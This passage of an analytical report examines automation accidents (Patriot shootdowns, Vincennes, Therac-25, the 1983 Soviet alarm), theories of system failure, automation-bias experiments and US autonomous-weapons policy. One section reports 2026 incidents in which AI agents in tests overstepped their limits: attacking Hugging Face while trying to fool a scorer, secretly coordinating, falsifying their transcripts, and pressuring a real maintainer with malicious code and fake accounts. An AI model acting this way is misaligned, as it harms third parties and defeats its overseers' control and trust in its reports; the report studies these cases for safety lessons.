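| Unforeseen failure | Small faults combine in a way nobody predicted and spread before anyone understands them | Both Patriot shootdowns | Charles Perrow for industry, Scharre for weapons |
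| Fast escalation | A machine misreads a rival's actions, and one side responds before people can check | The 1983 alarm | Scharre |
| No independent safeguard | A company replaces physical protection with software, so nothing else can stop a software fault | Therac-25 | Leveson and Turner |

### The supervisor who trusts too much

Hawley, the army psychologist who studied the Patriot shootdowns, wrote of an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" that in effect hands control to the machine. Scharre quotes the phrase to explain why the crew fired on the Tornado, and he thanks Hawley for commenting on his report. Scharre gives the shootdown as a reason for his claim about supervisors, which is middle-grade evidence that the story shaped the threat model. Hawley had already described the danger in 1992, so the shootdown confirmed a threat model he held before it happened.

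One dead transponder weakened all three safeguards that failed when the Tornado was shot down: the computer's classification, the electronic query and the person who approved the shot. Scharre describes the three as independent systems, but the crew's main check on the computer was the missing reply to the query, which the computer had already counted. If three safeguards are independent and each fails once in a hundred times, all three fail together only once in a million.

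Scharre also gives an example of too little trust. In 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flying normally, but the pilots misunderstood its behaviour and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. If people can trust a machine either too much or too little, a designer can't tell from an accident story which failure to expect from the operators of a new one.

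### Complexity and tight coupling

Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled* will sooner or later fail badly, even if competent people run them. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. He called it tightly coupled if a fault in one part spreads to others so fast that people have no time to work out what is happening.

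Scharre's main example was Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. In his retelling, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down but kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one.

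Any of these faults would have been easy to repair on its own. *Machine Failing*, Ding's article on military software, explains why Perrow thought better management could not be enough. Tight coupling calls for central control, because a small fault can become a disaster while people are still discussing it, but complexity calls for local control, because only the people working with the equipment know it well enough to improvise. Commanders faced a version of this dilemma in 2003 over whether Patriot batteries should be able to fire without asking permission.

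Scharre used the Patriot shootdowns to extend the theory to weapons. The F/A-18 case fits it well, since radar interference, an automatic setting and a misunderstood order combined in a way the tactical director did not expect. The Tornado case fits less well, because Scharre himself blames inadequate design and training for it and considers both the failure of the query and the crew's excessive trust preventable.

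None of the four accidents shaped Perrow's theory. His book came out before three of them, and the fourth, the 1983 alarm, was still secret at the time. Scharre writes that the Patriot cases "illustrate" normal accidents, which makes them the weakest grade of evidence.

Perrow's claim that accidents become inevitable over a long enough period is partly a matter of arithmetic. If every encounter with a friendly aircraft carries the same small chance p of a mistaken shot, the chance of at least one mistake in n encounters is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one mistake in two million observations is about 86 per cent. The same formula applies to simple devices, too. Perrow's two conditions are reasons to think that p is hard to estimate beforehand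 and hard to reduce below a certain level, but the fact that an accident happened doesn't support either of those claims.

Scharre's more original argument is about how much harm a failure can do before somebody stops it. He compares weapons that might carry the same radar-seeking sensor and make the same mistake about a target. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. Harpy, which circles while it searches for radars, can stay up for more than two and a half hours but destroys itself in its only attack. A hypothetical autonomous drone could search for 8 to 24 hours, attack several targets and return for more missiles. With four missiles, one drone could make four mistakes in a single flight, and a hundred drones with the same faulty program could make four hundred.

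Scharre's threat model of "mass fratricide" is that many autonomous weapons could make the same mistake at once. He argues that people are a natural protection, because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. That is only partly true, since organisations also train people to make the same mistakes. Patriot crews, for example, had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The 2003 shootdowns give the threat model limited support. Two Patriot batteries reportedly mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, but about sixty were in use and nothing like a mass failure followed. An identical fault in many machines produces simultaneous mistakes only if the machines also meet similar conditions.

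### Crises that move too fast

Everyone at a nuclear power plant wants the equipment to run safely, but weapons and warning systems have to work against an enemy. Scharre argues that this makes accidents more likely because each side has incomplete information, hurries to keep up with the other and may try to deceive the other's machines. In 1983, for instance, Soviet leaders could have used the hotline to ask the Americans whether they had fired, but a denial would have been almost useless because an attacker would also have said no.

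Scharre's account of the alarm is more careful than many others. He writes that a human in the loop "may have saved humanity" but admits that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. He presents the alarm as a reason to keep people in such decisions, and it is middle-grade evidence for that recommendation.

The 1983 alarm is much weaker evidence that machines escalate crises, because nothing escalated. The computer could only send a warning. To escalate a crisis at machine speed, a computer also needs authority to act, and usually a rival whose computers react in turn. Scharre uses other examples for this part of the threat model. He cites the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices, and imagines an armed drone on patrol during a period of tension, whose program might in effect decide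 whether to start a war. Horowitz also uses an imagined case, a Cuban Missile Crisis with autonomous ships. The danger may be real, but in the most famous story used to illustrate it, people had enough time to decide what to do.

### Products without a second line of defence

In the Therac-25 threat model, a company trusts its software because an earlier product seemed safe, removes the hardware that had been hiding the software's mistakes, and then dismisses customers' reports of injuries.

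Leveson and Turner drew this general lesson themselves and gave the accidents as their reason, so the evidence of influence is again of the middle grade. It is stronger than in Scharre's case, in that Leveson and Turner had also reconstructed the accidents. The link with AI is less direct, since Dobbe, for example, takes the lessons mainly from a book that Leveson published nearly twenty years later.

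Figures that Scharre collected help explain why better programming alone is not enough. Industry software averages 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, and rigorous testing has sometimes brought this down to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at the lower rates it would contain at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA reduced errors in the space shuttle's software to almost none, but it had large teams checking only about 500,000 lines.

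A backup also has to be independent of what it protects against. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the 2011 earthquake cut off the power supply and caused the tsunami that flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. Engineers had prepared for a power failure and for a flood, but not for a single event that caused both on this scale.

### Three explanations of the same accidents

Perrow's critics accept that dangerous technology can be complex and tightly coupled but deny that this makes serious accidents unavoidable. They point to *high-reliability organisations*, which keep accidents rare through training, culture and deference to expertise. Researchers developed the idea partly by studying the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. According to *Machine Failing*, such organisations answer Perrow's dilemma by having senior officers control routine work but letting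 experienced operators take over, and even bypass procedures, when something goes wrong.

Ding thinks that both camps start too late, after the equipment has reached its users. In his account, the waterfall method, which brings operators in only near the end, causes accidents in three ways. Developers build displays that are hard to use under pressure, they overlook hazards that an experienced operator would have recognised, and by the time testers find a hazard, changing the design is too expensive.

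Aegis is Ding's best example. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who had wanted the display to show changes in altitude, told him that the Navy discussed the software requirements with the contractor in a single meeting of a few hours. Ding also counted names in the public inquiry report on the Vincennes. It mentions Captain Rogers more than seventy times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. The count is little evidence of what caused the shootdown, but it does show that the investigators paid more attention to the captain than to the system's developer.

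Evidence for all three views is easy to find in the same accidents. Ding makes the comparison for the two American military cases, and it works about as well for the other two.

| Accident | Normal accident | High-reliability view | Early design and procurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | A quick correction at the keyboard upset tasks that shared data | The manufacturer did not learn from reports of injuries | Designers left out hardware interlocks |
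| Vincennes | A track number passed to another aircraft at a bad moment | Some key staff had little experience with the system | The large screens did not show altitude |
| Patriot | Interference produced a missile track with no missile | Crews learned rote drills | Known identification faults stayed in the system |
| 1983 alarm | Sun, satellite and clouds lined up | An officer who knew the system could reject its report | The system entered service before it was ready |

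An explanation that fits every accident in hindsight has not been tested much. Investigators of a large failure nearly always find an odd coincidence, organisational weaknesses and a regrettable design decision, so each theorist can pick out the facts that matter to their own theory.

The theories can also all be true. Ding accepts that procurement may explain why an armed force ends up with complex, tightly coupled equipment, or why its crews cannot become highly reliable. The theories differ most in what they recommend. Perrow concluded that people must accept the risks of some systems, redesign them radically or shut them down. A supporter of the high-reliability view would spend money on training and experienced staff, while Ding would involve operators when the contractor starts writing requirements.

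### Evidence that could separate them

*Machine Failing* proposes a sensible test. A case strongly favours Ding's theory if the accident came from a known weakness that had arisen in development, had not made the system more complex and could not have been overcome by more training. Patriot's tendency to misidentify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles seems to qualify, because testers had noticed it before the war. But Ding quotes Scharre's observation that the Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators' training, so a supporter of the high-reliability view could fairly reply that the Army should have tried training first.

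Evidence that a defect was known before an accident is more convincing than criticism made afterwards, but it can also mislead. Large systems have many known defects, and people remember the ones that preceded a disaster. A report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, partly avoids this problem. It came out three weeks after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, but the auditors had finished their interviews in March 1988. They listed many limits on the tests of Aegis, including the use of a test site on land and the lack of real missile firings. Critics also found that crews could guess when and from where a simulated attack would come. The auditors examined five other weapon systems too. If those systems had equally poor tests and no comparable accidents, the tests would explain less about the shootdown than Ding suggests.

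To compare Perrow with his critics, researchers need organisations that run similar equipment in different ways for a long time. The Navy's submarine safety programme, with no losses in 54 years, is a useful case. At the old rate of one loss every three years, the Navy would have expected 18 losses in that time, and the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 66 million, so the risk clearly fell. But a fleet that loses a submarine every 18 years on average still has about a 5 per cent chance of going 54 years without a loss. Even this record therefore cannot refute Perrow's claim that an accident will come eventually, and it is hard to imagine a record that could. The testable part of his theory is that good organisations reach a point where further effort no longer reduces the risk.

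Testing Ding's theory requires comparing systems that were developed in different ways. Three of his four cases are accidents involving waterfall software, but the military usually developed software that way, so most systems without accidents were probably waterfall projects too. His fourth case is a planning program that Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software factory, developed with frequent help from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, Kessel Run's engineers fixed an overload within 12 hours, and the Air Force moved more than 120,000 people. The success is encouraging, but scheduling flights is different from identifying targets in seconds. The Navy has begun to update Aegis more continuously, and the system's future record could provide a better test.

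The 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors, also counts against one part of the high-reliability view. The destroyer's captain did not fully understand its automated steering and had got used to running it in a backup mode, which removed some safeguards. Freedom to work around the system, which is supposed to make an organisation safer, made this accident more likely.

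### What none of the four machines did

In all four accidents, the machine did something the people in charge did not want, but it was not working around them. The Therac-25's program did not represent any goal that an operator might obstruct. The Patriot system fired on 2 April 2003 because of the combination of its settings and the tactical director's order. The stories therefore leave out a threat that is now the subject of much discussion about AI, which is that a system might find its own way past the limits people have set.

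A widely reported story about such a system described a US Air Force simulation that never took place (Wood, 2023). In the story, which the Guardian reported in June 2023, a drone "killed" its operator, who kept stopping it from attacking targets. According to Wood's *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, the colonel who told the story explained that he had meant a thought experiment, and that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Some critics of autonomous weapons continued to use the story after the correction.

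Three years later, real AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves using other software, did something related. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had set up a way to communicate, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and later as a result of models using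 misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

Another incident occurred that month during a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, conditions that differ from public use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 test runs.

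In both incidents, the operators had asked the models to complete a test, and the models tried to do so by means the operators had not allowed. They did not invent a purpose unrelated to their work. The incidents still differ clearly from the events of 1983 and 2003, because nobody had to misread a display or give a careless order for the models to exceed their limits.

### Old lessons and new agents

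The strongest lesson to carry over from the Therac-25 is the need for a circuit that cuts off the beam whatever goes wrong in the program. AISI followed the same reasoning when it wrote, after its own incident, that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar point about several incidents in 2026, telling Scientific American, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

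Martin also warned against treating these cases as the same. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of the test environment, AISI had deliberately provided a way out, and in tests by Anthropic and Meta a mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic reports that its model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. That incident is closer to the old accidents because the model was working from false information about its surroundings.

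Perrow's complexity also has a counterpart in the Hugging Face case. The agents communicated through a shared service for installing software, a use its designers had not intended. METR understood that the service was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Scharre's worry about many copies of one program repeating a mistake is relevant too, but these agents also divided up the work and together achieved things that none could have managed alone.

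Giving the decision-maker better information is a less promising remedy than it was on the Vincennes. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident with simulated responses, so nobody could be hurt. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly said an attack would harm a real person, but when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample they observed. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 samples out of 25.

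The model often justified its actions by stating that the maintainer was simulated. It inferred this, for instance, from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every justification the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This resembles the scenario fulfilment suspected on the Vincennes, but here the misreading also removed an objection to finishing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They found invalid justifications in other models too. In one experiment, six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they stated, when asked in separate runs, that attacking would harm real people.

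The old accidents offer even less guidance on keeping a trustworthy record. Fogarty could compare the crew's memories with the Aegis tapes because Aegis had no means or reason to alter them. At OpenAI, some agents investigated how to change the transcripts of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Investigators in that position have to decide how far to trust a machine's report about other machines, and they can trust it too much, just as a supervisor can.

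A safeguard for a radiotherapy machine only has to detect a dangerous beam, because the beam won't try to evade it. Scharre considered opponents who study a system for weaknesses, but he meant enemies attacking from outside. For agents like those of July 2026, engineers must also plan for a system that probes its own safeguards, perhaps in hundreds of copies at once.

### What an analogy can establish

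Old accidents can still teach us something despite these differences. A single case can show a possible route to harm, though not how likely it is, even though Patriot's computer followed hand-written rules. If one crew approved a computer's mistake because they had no separate information, the designers of a new weapon should ask what separate information their own operators will have.

A real accident is better evidence of this kind than a thought experiment. The colonel's drone scenario was plausible, but each step was invented, and a step that looks easy in a story may be impossible in practice. The Tornado shootdown proves that every step in its chain could happen, all within about a minute.

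To judge how likely an accident is, people need to know how often the same conditions arose and nothing went wrong. For Patriot there is at least a rough figure, two aircraft lost in about 41,000 sorties. That figure covers one system in one war, and applying it to a system that learns from data or faces different threats would be reckless.

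## What experiments show about trusting machines too much

Experiments can measure how often people defer to a faulty machine, because researchers decide when the machine will be wrong and count how many people follow it anyway. Accident stories cannot show this rate, since hardly anyone records the times they overrule a machine. Psychologists began running these experiments with simulated cockpits in the 1990s.

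### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching a map and several gauges. Over the eight flights, the student had to press a button in response to 100 events on the map or gauges. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

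The aid was designed to fail twelve times. It did not report six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41 per cent), an error of omission each time. Students without an aid missed 0.18 (3 per cent). On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, an error of commission each time, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

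On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82 per cent when it was right 94 per cent of the time. Those who felt most strongly that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for the others. By Skitka's averages, they gave about 11 more correct responses than the others on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable for a student exercise but not for a missile battery.

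Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put pilots who flew with computerised displays through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes what appears to be the same trial. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. When pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. This result makes the Vincennes crew's false memories of a diving aircraft less surprising.

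Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs also didn't help, but showing them several ratings of each candidate instead of a single score did.

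People might follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the other evidence, or because they look at it and believe the machine anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls these weak and strong automation bias, and associates the weak kind with negligence. Skitka tried to tell them apart by asking 70 students to imagine an aircraft with a damaged engine. The computer recommended shutting down one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was, and they generally believed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. The errors in the simulator therefore probably happened because people didn't look at the other evidence.

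If so, telling people to look should help, and Skitka tested this in another experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 working in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did training that said students must verify. A second crew member didn't help either, although that person was also busy with multiplication problems. Teaching students about automation bias itself did reduce errors of commission. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, or 43 per cent, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. The teaching had no effect on errors of omission.

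### What the Navy tried after the Vincennes

After the shootdown of Flight 655, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, wrote that two incidents prompted it. The captain of USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held fire, and it attacked his ship, while the captain of USS Vincennes fired on an airliner. Only making crews slower to shoot would have prevented the second mistake but risked more like the first. Because Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly worked on the programme, their account is strong evidence that the incidents influenced naval displays and training, but not that they influenced rules for AI.

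*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes simulations in which experienced officers used the Navy's existing equipment. The officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and mixed up which aircraft were climbing and which were descending. Some kept their first impression of a threat whatever they learned later. Each of these mistakes corresponds to one of the competing explanations for the altitude error on the Vincennes before the 1988 shootdown, which the paper misdates to 1986. The simulations show that each explanation is plausible, but not which mistake happened that day.

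The researchers then designed a display so that the officers had less to remember. It plotted each aircraft's past height and distance, with an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Another panel listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, along with the assumptions behind that judgement. They deliberately left most of the decision-making to the officers.

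Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of this display, each running two scenarios with it and two without. With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario, though not near the end. They also took more of the required defensive actions in time and needed less talk to clarify what was happening.

These results are encouraging, but Morrison and colleagues did not report how many harmless aircraft the teams engaged. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such mistakes, but that was only their opinion. The crew of the Stark needed to act sooner against a real threat, but to know whether the display would have helped Flight 655, the Navy would have had to measure how often it prevented a mistaken shot.

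TADMUS also studied training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to combine training with the new displays in the programme's last phase. This made sense because officers in the eight-team trial had very little experience with the display, and their performance might have changed with practice.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

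In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as one reason to study how people use military AI. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

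People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners overestimating how much they understand.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. The advice in the survey was right or wrong at random. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, and guessing would have produced 2.5, so many had good reason to want help. The share of changes that were improvements is more informative. According to a figure in the appendix, among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This supports the view that knowledge helps people use advice well, whether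 or not it makes them follow less of it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

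The difference is large, but its cause is unclear. The cadets may have learned good habits from their military training, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds against the civilians' 52 per cent, and adjusting for five practice rounds removes only some of the effect of skill. They were volunteers from a single American institution and took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

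The cadets also seem to have used advice more thoughtfully than the young civilians did. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the civilians treated the two almost the same. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called *algorithm aversion*. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 45.1 per cent, and they conclude that this mistake was far more common than over-trust. Their historical example is the Vincennes, and they repeat Kahn and colleagues' false claim from 2024 that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian.

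The figure of about 45 per cent is probably much too high. The paper states that it analysed rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals don't fit. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580. The paper counts 1,592, so it must have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. It also defines following the advice as changing one's answer, so a participant who was right from the start and whom the AI then confirmed would seem to have rejected correct advice. The paper does concede that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

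Horowitz and Kahn cite other research that supports algorithm aversion, in which people trusted a normally reliable system less after it failed. Operators who see many false alarms may also come to distrust the system and then ignore a real alarm.

Designs that make people examine the evidence themselves seem to work better than simple warnings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin draw this conclusion from Conti and Romeo's (2025) review of automation bias, and add that explanations can backfire if they are simplistic or hard to follow. This matters for language models, which can produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer. The AI adviser in the aircraft experiments offered only an identification, so those experiments do not show whether an argument from a language model would make people check more or less.

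### When a human check helps

An aid can cause automation bias and still reduce the total number of mistakes. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI advice raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. That is fewer than two mistakes per hundred diagnoses, whereas the advice reduced mistakes by about nine per hundred overall.

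Adding a person to an automatic system raises the reverse problem, because the person may overrule the machine when it is right as well as when it is wrong. People also misjudge targets when no computer is involved. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. That figure doesn't show how often soldiers misidentify targets, because it leaves out their correct decisions.

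A small example with invented rates shows how the balance can shift. Suppose a warning system raises 1,000 alarms, and an operator must approve each one before a weapon fires. The operator rejects 60 per cent of the false alarms but also 5 per cent of the real ones.

| Invented example | 20% of alarms are false | 2% of alarms are false |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken shots without the operator | 200 | 20 |
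| Mistaken shots with the operator | 80 | 8 |
| Real threats the operator rejects | 40 | 49 |
| Total mistakes without the operator | 200 | 20 |
| Total mistakes with the operator | 120 | 57 |

The operator is equally skilled in both cases. With the less accurate machine, the operator's check prevents 120 mistakes and adds 40. With the more accurate one, it prevents 12 and adds 49, because there are more real alarms to reject by mistake.

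In general, let p be the share of alarms that are false, r the share of false alarms that the operator rejects, and w the share of real alarms that the operator wrongly rejects. The operator's check reduces total mistakes if p × r is greater than (1 − p) × w. With the rates above, this happens when more than about 7.7 per cent of alarms are false. Automation bias lowers r, and algorithm aversion raises w.

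The operator also needs some way to tell false alarms from real ones. An operator with no information beyond what the machine has already used may reject both kinds at the same rate. The check then reduces mistakes only if more than half the alarms are false. Telling such an operator to be more sceptical would raise both rejection rates together.

Some mistakes are worse than others, so counting them is not enough. With the more accurate machine, the operator prevents 12 mistaken shots but adds 49 missed threats, so the check is worthwhile only if a mistaken shot is more than about four times as bad as a missed threat. A nuclear launch would easily meet that condition, but a Patriot battery might not, since a missile that gets through can kill more people than a mistaken shot at a fighter.

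### From the laboratory to the accidents

None of these experiments reproduced the conditions of the four minutes on the Vincennes. In the aircraft surveys, people had a few seconds, worked alone and had no reason to fear for their lives. The simulated flights in Skitka's first experiment lasted just over an hour in total, while a Patriot crew might wait for days before anything happened. The TADMUS scenarios came closest, with expert teams facing several ambiguous aircraft at once, but eight teams are too few to estimate how often a rare mistake occurs.

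These experiments may understate how often people over-trust real equipment. In the aircraft surveys about half the advice was wrong, whereas a weapon accepted into military service should be right much more often. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. But trained crews may over-trust less, because they know their equipment better than students or members of the public do and have much stronger reasons to be careful.

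Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, unlike the operators in several of the accidents, so students who followed a wrong instruction were clearly failing to use good evidence. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler had no such gauge, so her decision to continue doesn't demonstrate automation bias. The experiments still support the case for hardware protection, because even people who had accurate gauges and had been warned that the computer could be wrong often failed to notice its mistakes.

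The Tornado shootdown is closer to an error of commission, since the Patriot crew acted on a wrong classification. The West Point results and Skitka's training experiment give some reason to think that better preparation could have made the crew more critical. But the crew had little other evidence to examine, so training would have helped mainly by leading them to wait longer before firing. The experiments have little bearing on the F/A-18 shootdown, where the tactical director misunderstood what his order would do.

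The Vincennes crew relied on one another's reports while the computer had the correct altitude. Participants in the aircraft experiments accepted advice from people about as readily as from an AI, and the most persuasive adviser in the larger survey was a well-tested human analyst. These results suggest that ordinary trust in a colleague explains the crew's mistake, without any special distrust of computers. They also give reason to doubt that a control room full of people will correct one person's error, as does Skitka's finding that a second crew member made no difference.

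Petrov's position was most like that of Skitka's students with the damaged engine, because he could compare the computer's report with the satellite picture and had some idea of how far to trust the computer. Most of the students chose the better source when they knew which it was. They did so calmly and on paper, so the comparison doesn't diminish Petrov's composure. But it suggests that an officer without the picture, or without Petrov's knowledge of the system's faults, would have been much less likely to reach the same conclusion.

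## How the accidents were used in rules on human control

Governments have mostly responded to the danger of faulty automation by requiring people to keep some control over it. Several of their rules closely match the lessons of the Patriot shootdowns or the 1983 alarm. This is weak evidence that those events influenced the rules, though, because psychologists, lawyers and engineers reached similar conclusions without relying on them.

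### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set out one of the first national policies on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The directive, an internal order to the armed services, aims in part to prevent "unintended engagements", in which the use of force harms people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. Its definition of failure includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding errors, lost communications and unexpected battlefield situations, as well as broken equipment. Most of the causes that investigators found for the 2003 shootdowns would fit one of these categories.

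The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve every shot, though many people think it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an army colonel working on defences against drones who said in 2021 that such approval was required, and calls him "simply wrong". The armed services may develop an autonomous weapon if senior officials approve it before formal development and again before it enters service.

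Even this review exempts much of what Patriot does. Under the 2012 rules, a supervised weapon could defend a manned base against very fast or very numerous attacks without the senior officials' approval, as long as it did not select people as targets. A Patriot battery set to intercept ballistic missiles automatically would seem to qualify, and a battery in that mode shot down the F/A-18. The exemption makes sense because a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can approve a shot. But drafters who saw the shootdown mainly as a warning against automatic fire would probably not have exempted automatic fire from their strictest check. If they had Patriot in mind, they are more likely to have seen a problem of testing and training, which the directive covers in detail.

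The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original and changed some of these requirements.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Similar problem with Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls and displays | Trained operators can readily understand them | They also show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take | An officer did not realise that "ready" would lead to a launch |
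| Testing | Must "ensure" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions | Must give "sufficient confidence" that it does | Tests had revealed misclassifications that later software did not fully correct |
| Training | Operators understand the limits of the system's autonomy | The same | Crews learned rote drills and heard little about known errors |
| After the first tests | New tests whenever the system changes | Also monitoring for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests | The computer's criteria covered missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq had |

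The new wording on displays is the closest match to any of the accidents. On 2 April 2003, the tactical director lacked a screen that made clear what the system would do next. However, the wording did not appear until twenty years after the shootdown, and it would be sensible advice for any automated machine.

Neither version of the directive names Patriot, Aegis or any accident. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original, and in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) he annotated the new version almost clause by clause. He called the change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement but did not comment on the new wording about displays. He mentioned Patriot and Aegis only as examples of weapons with autonomous modes.

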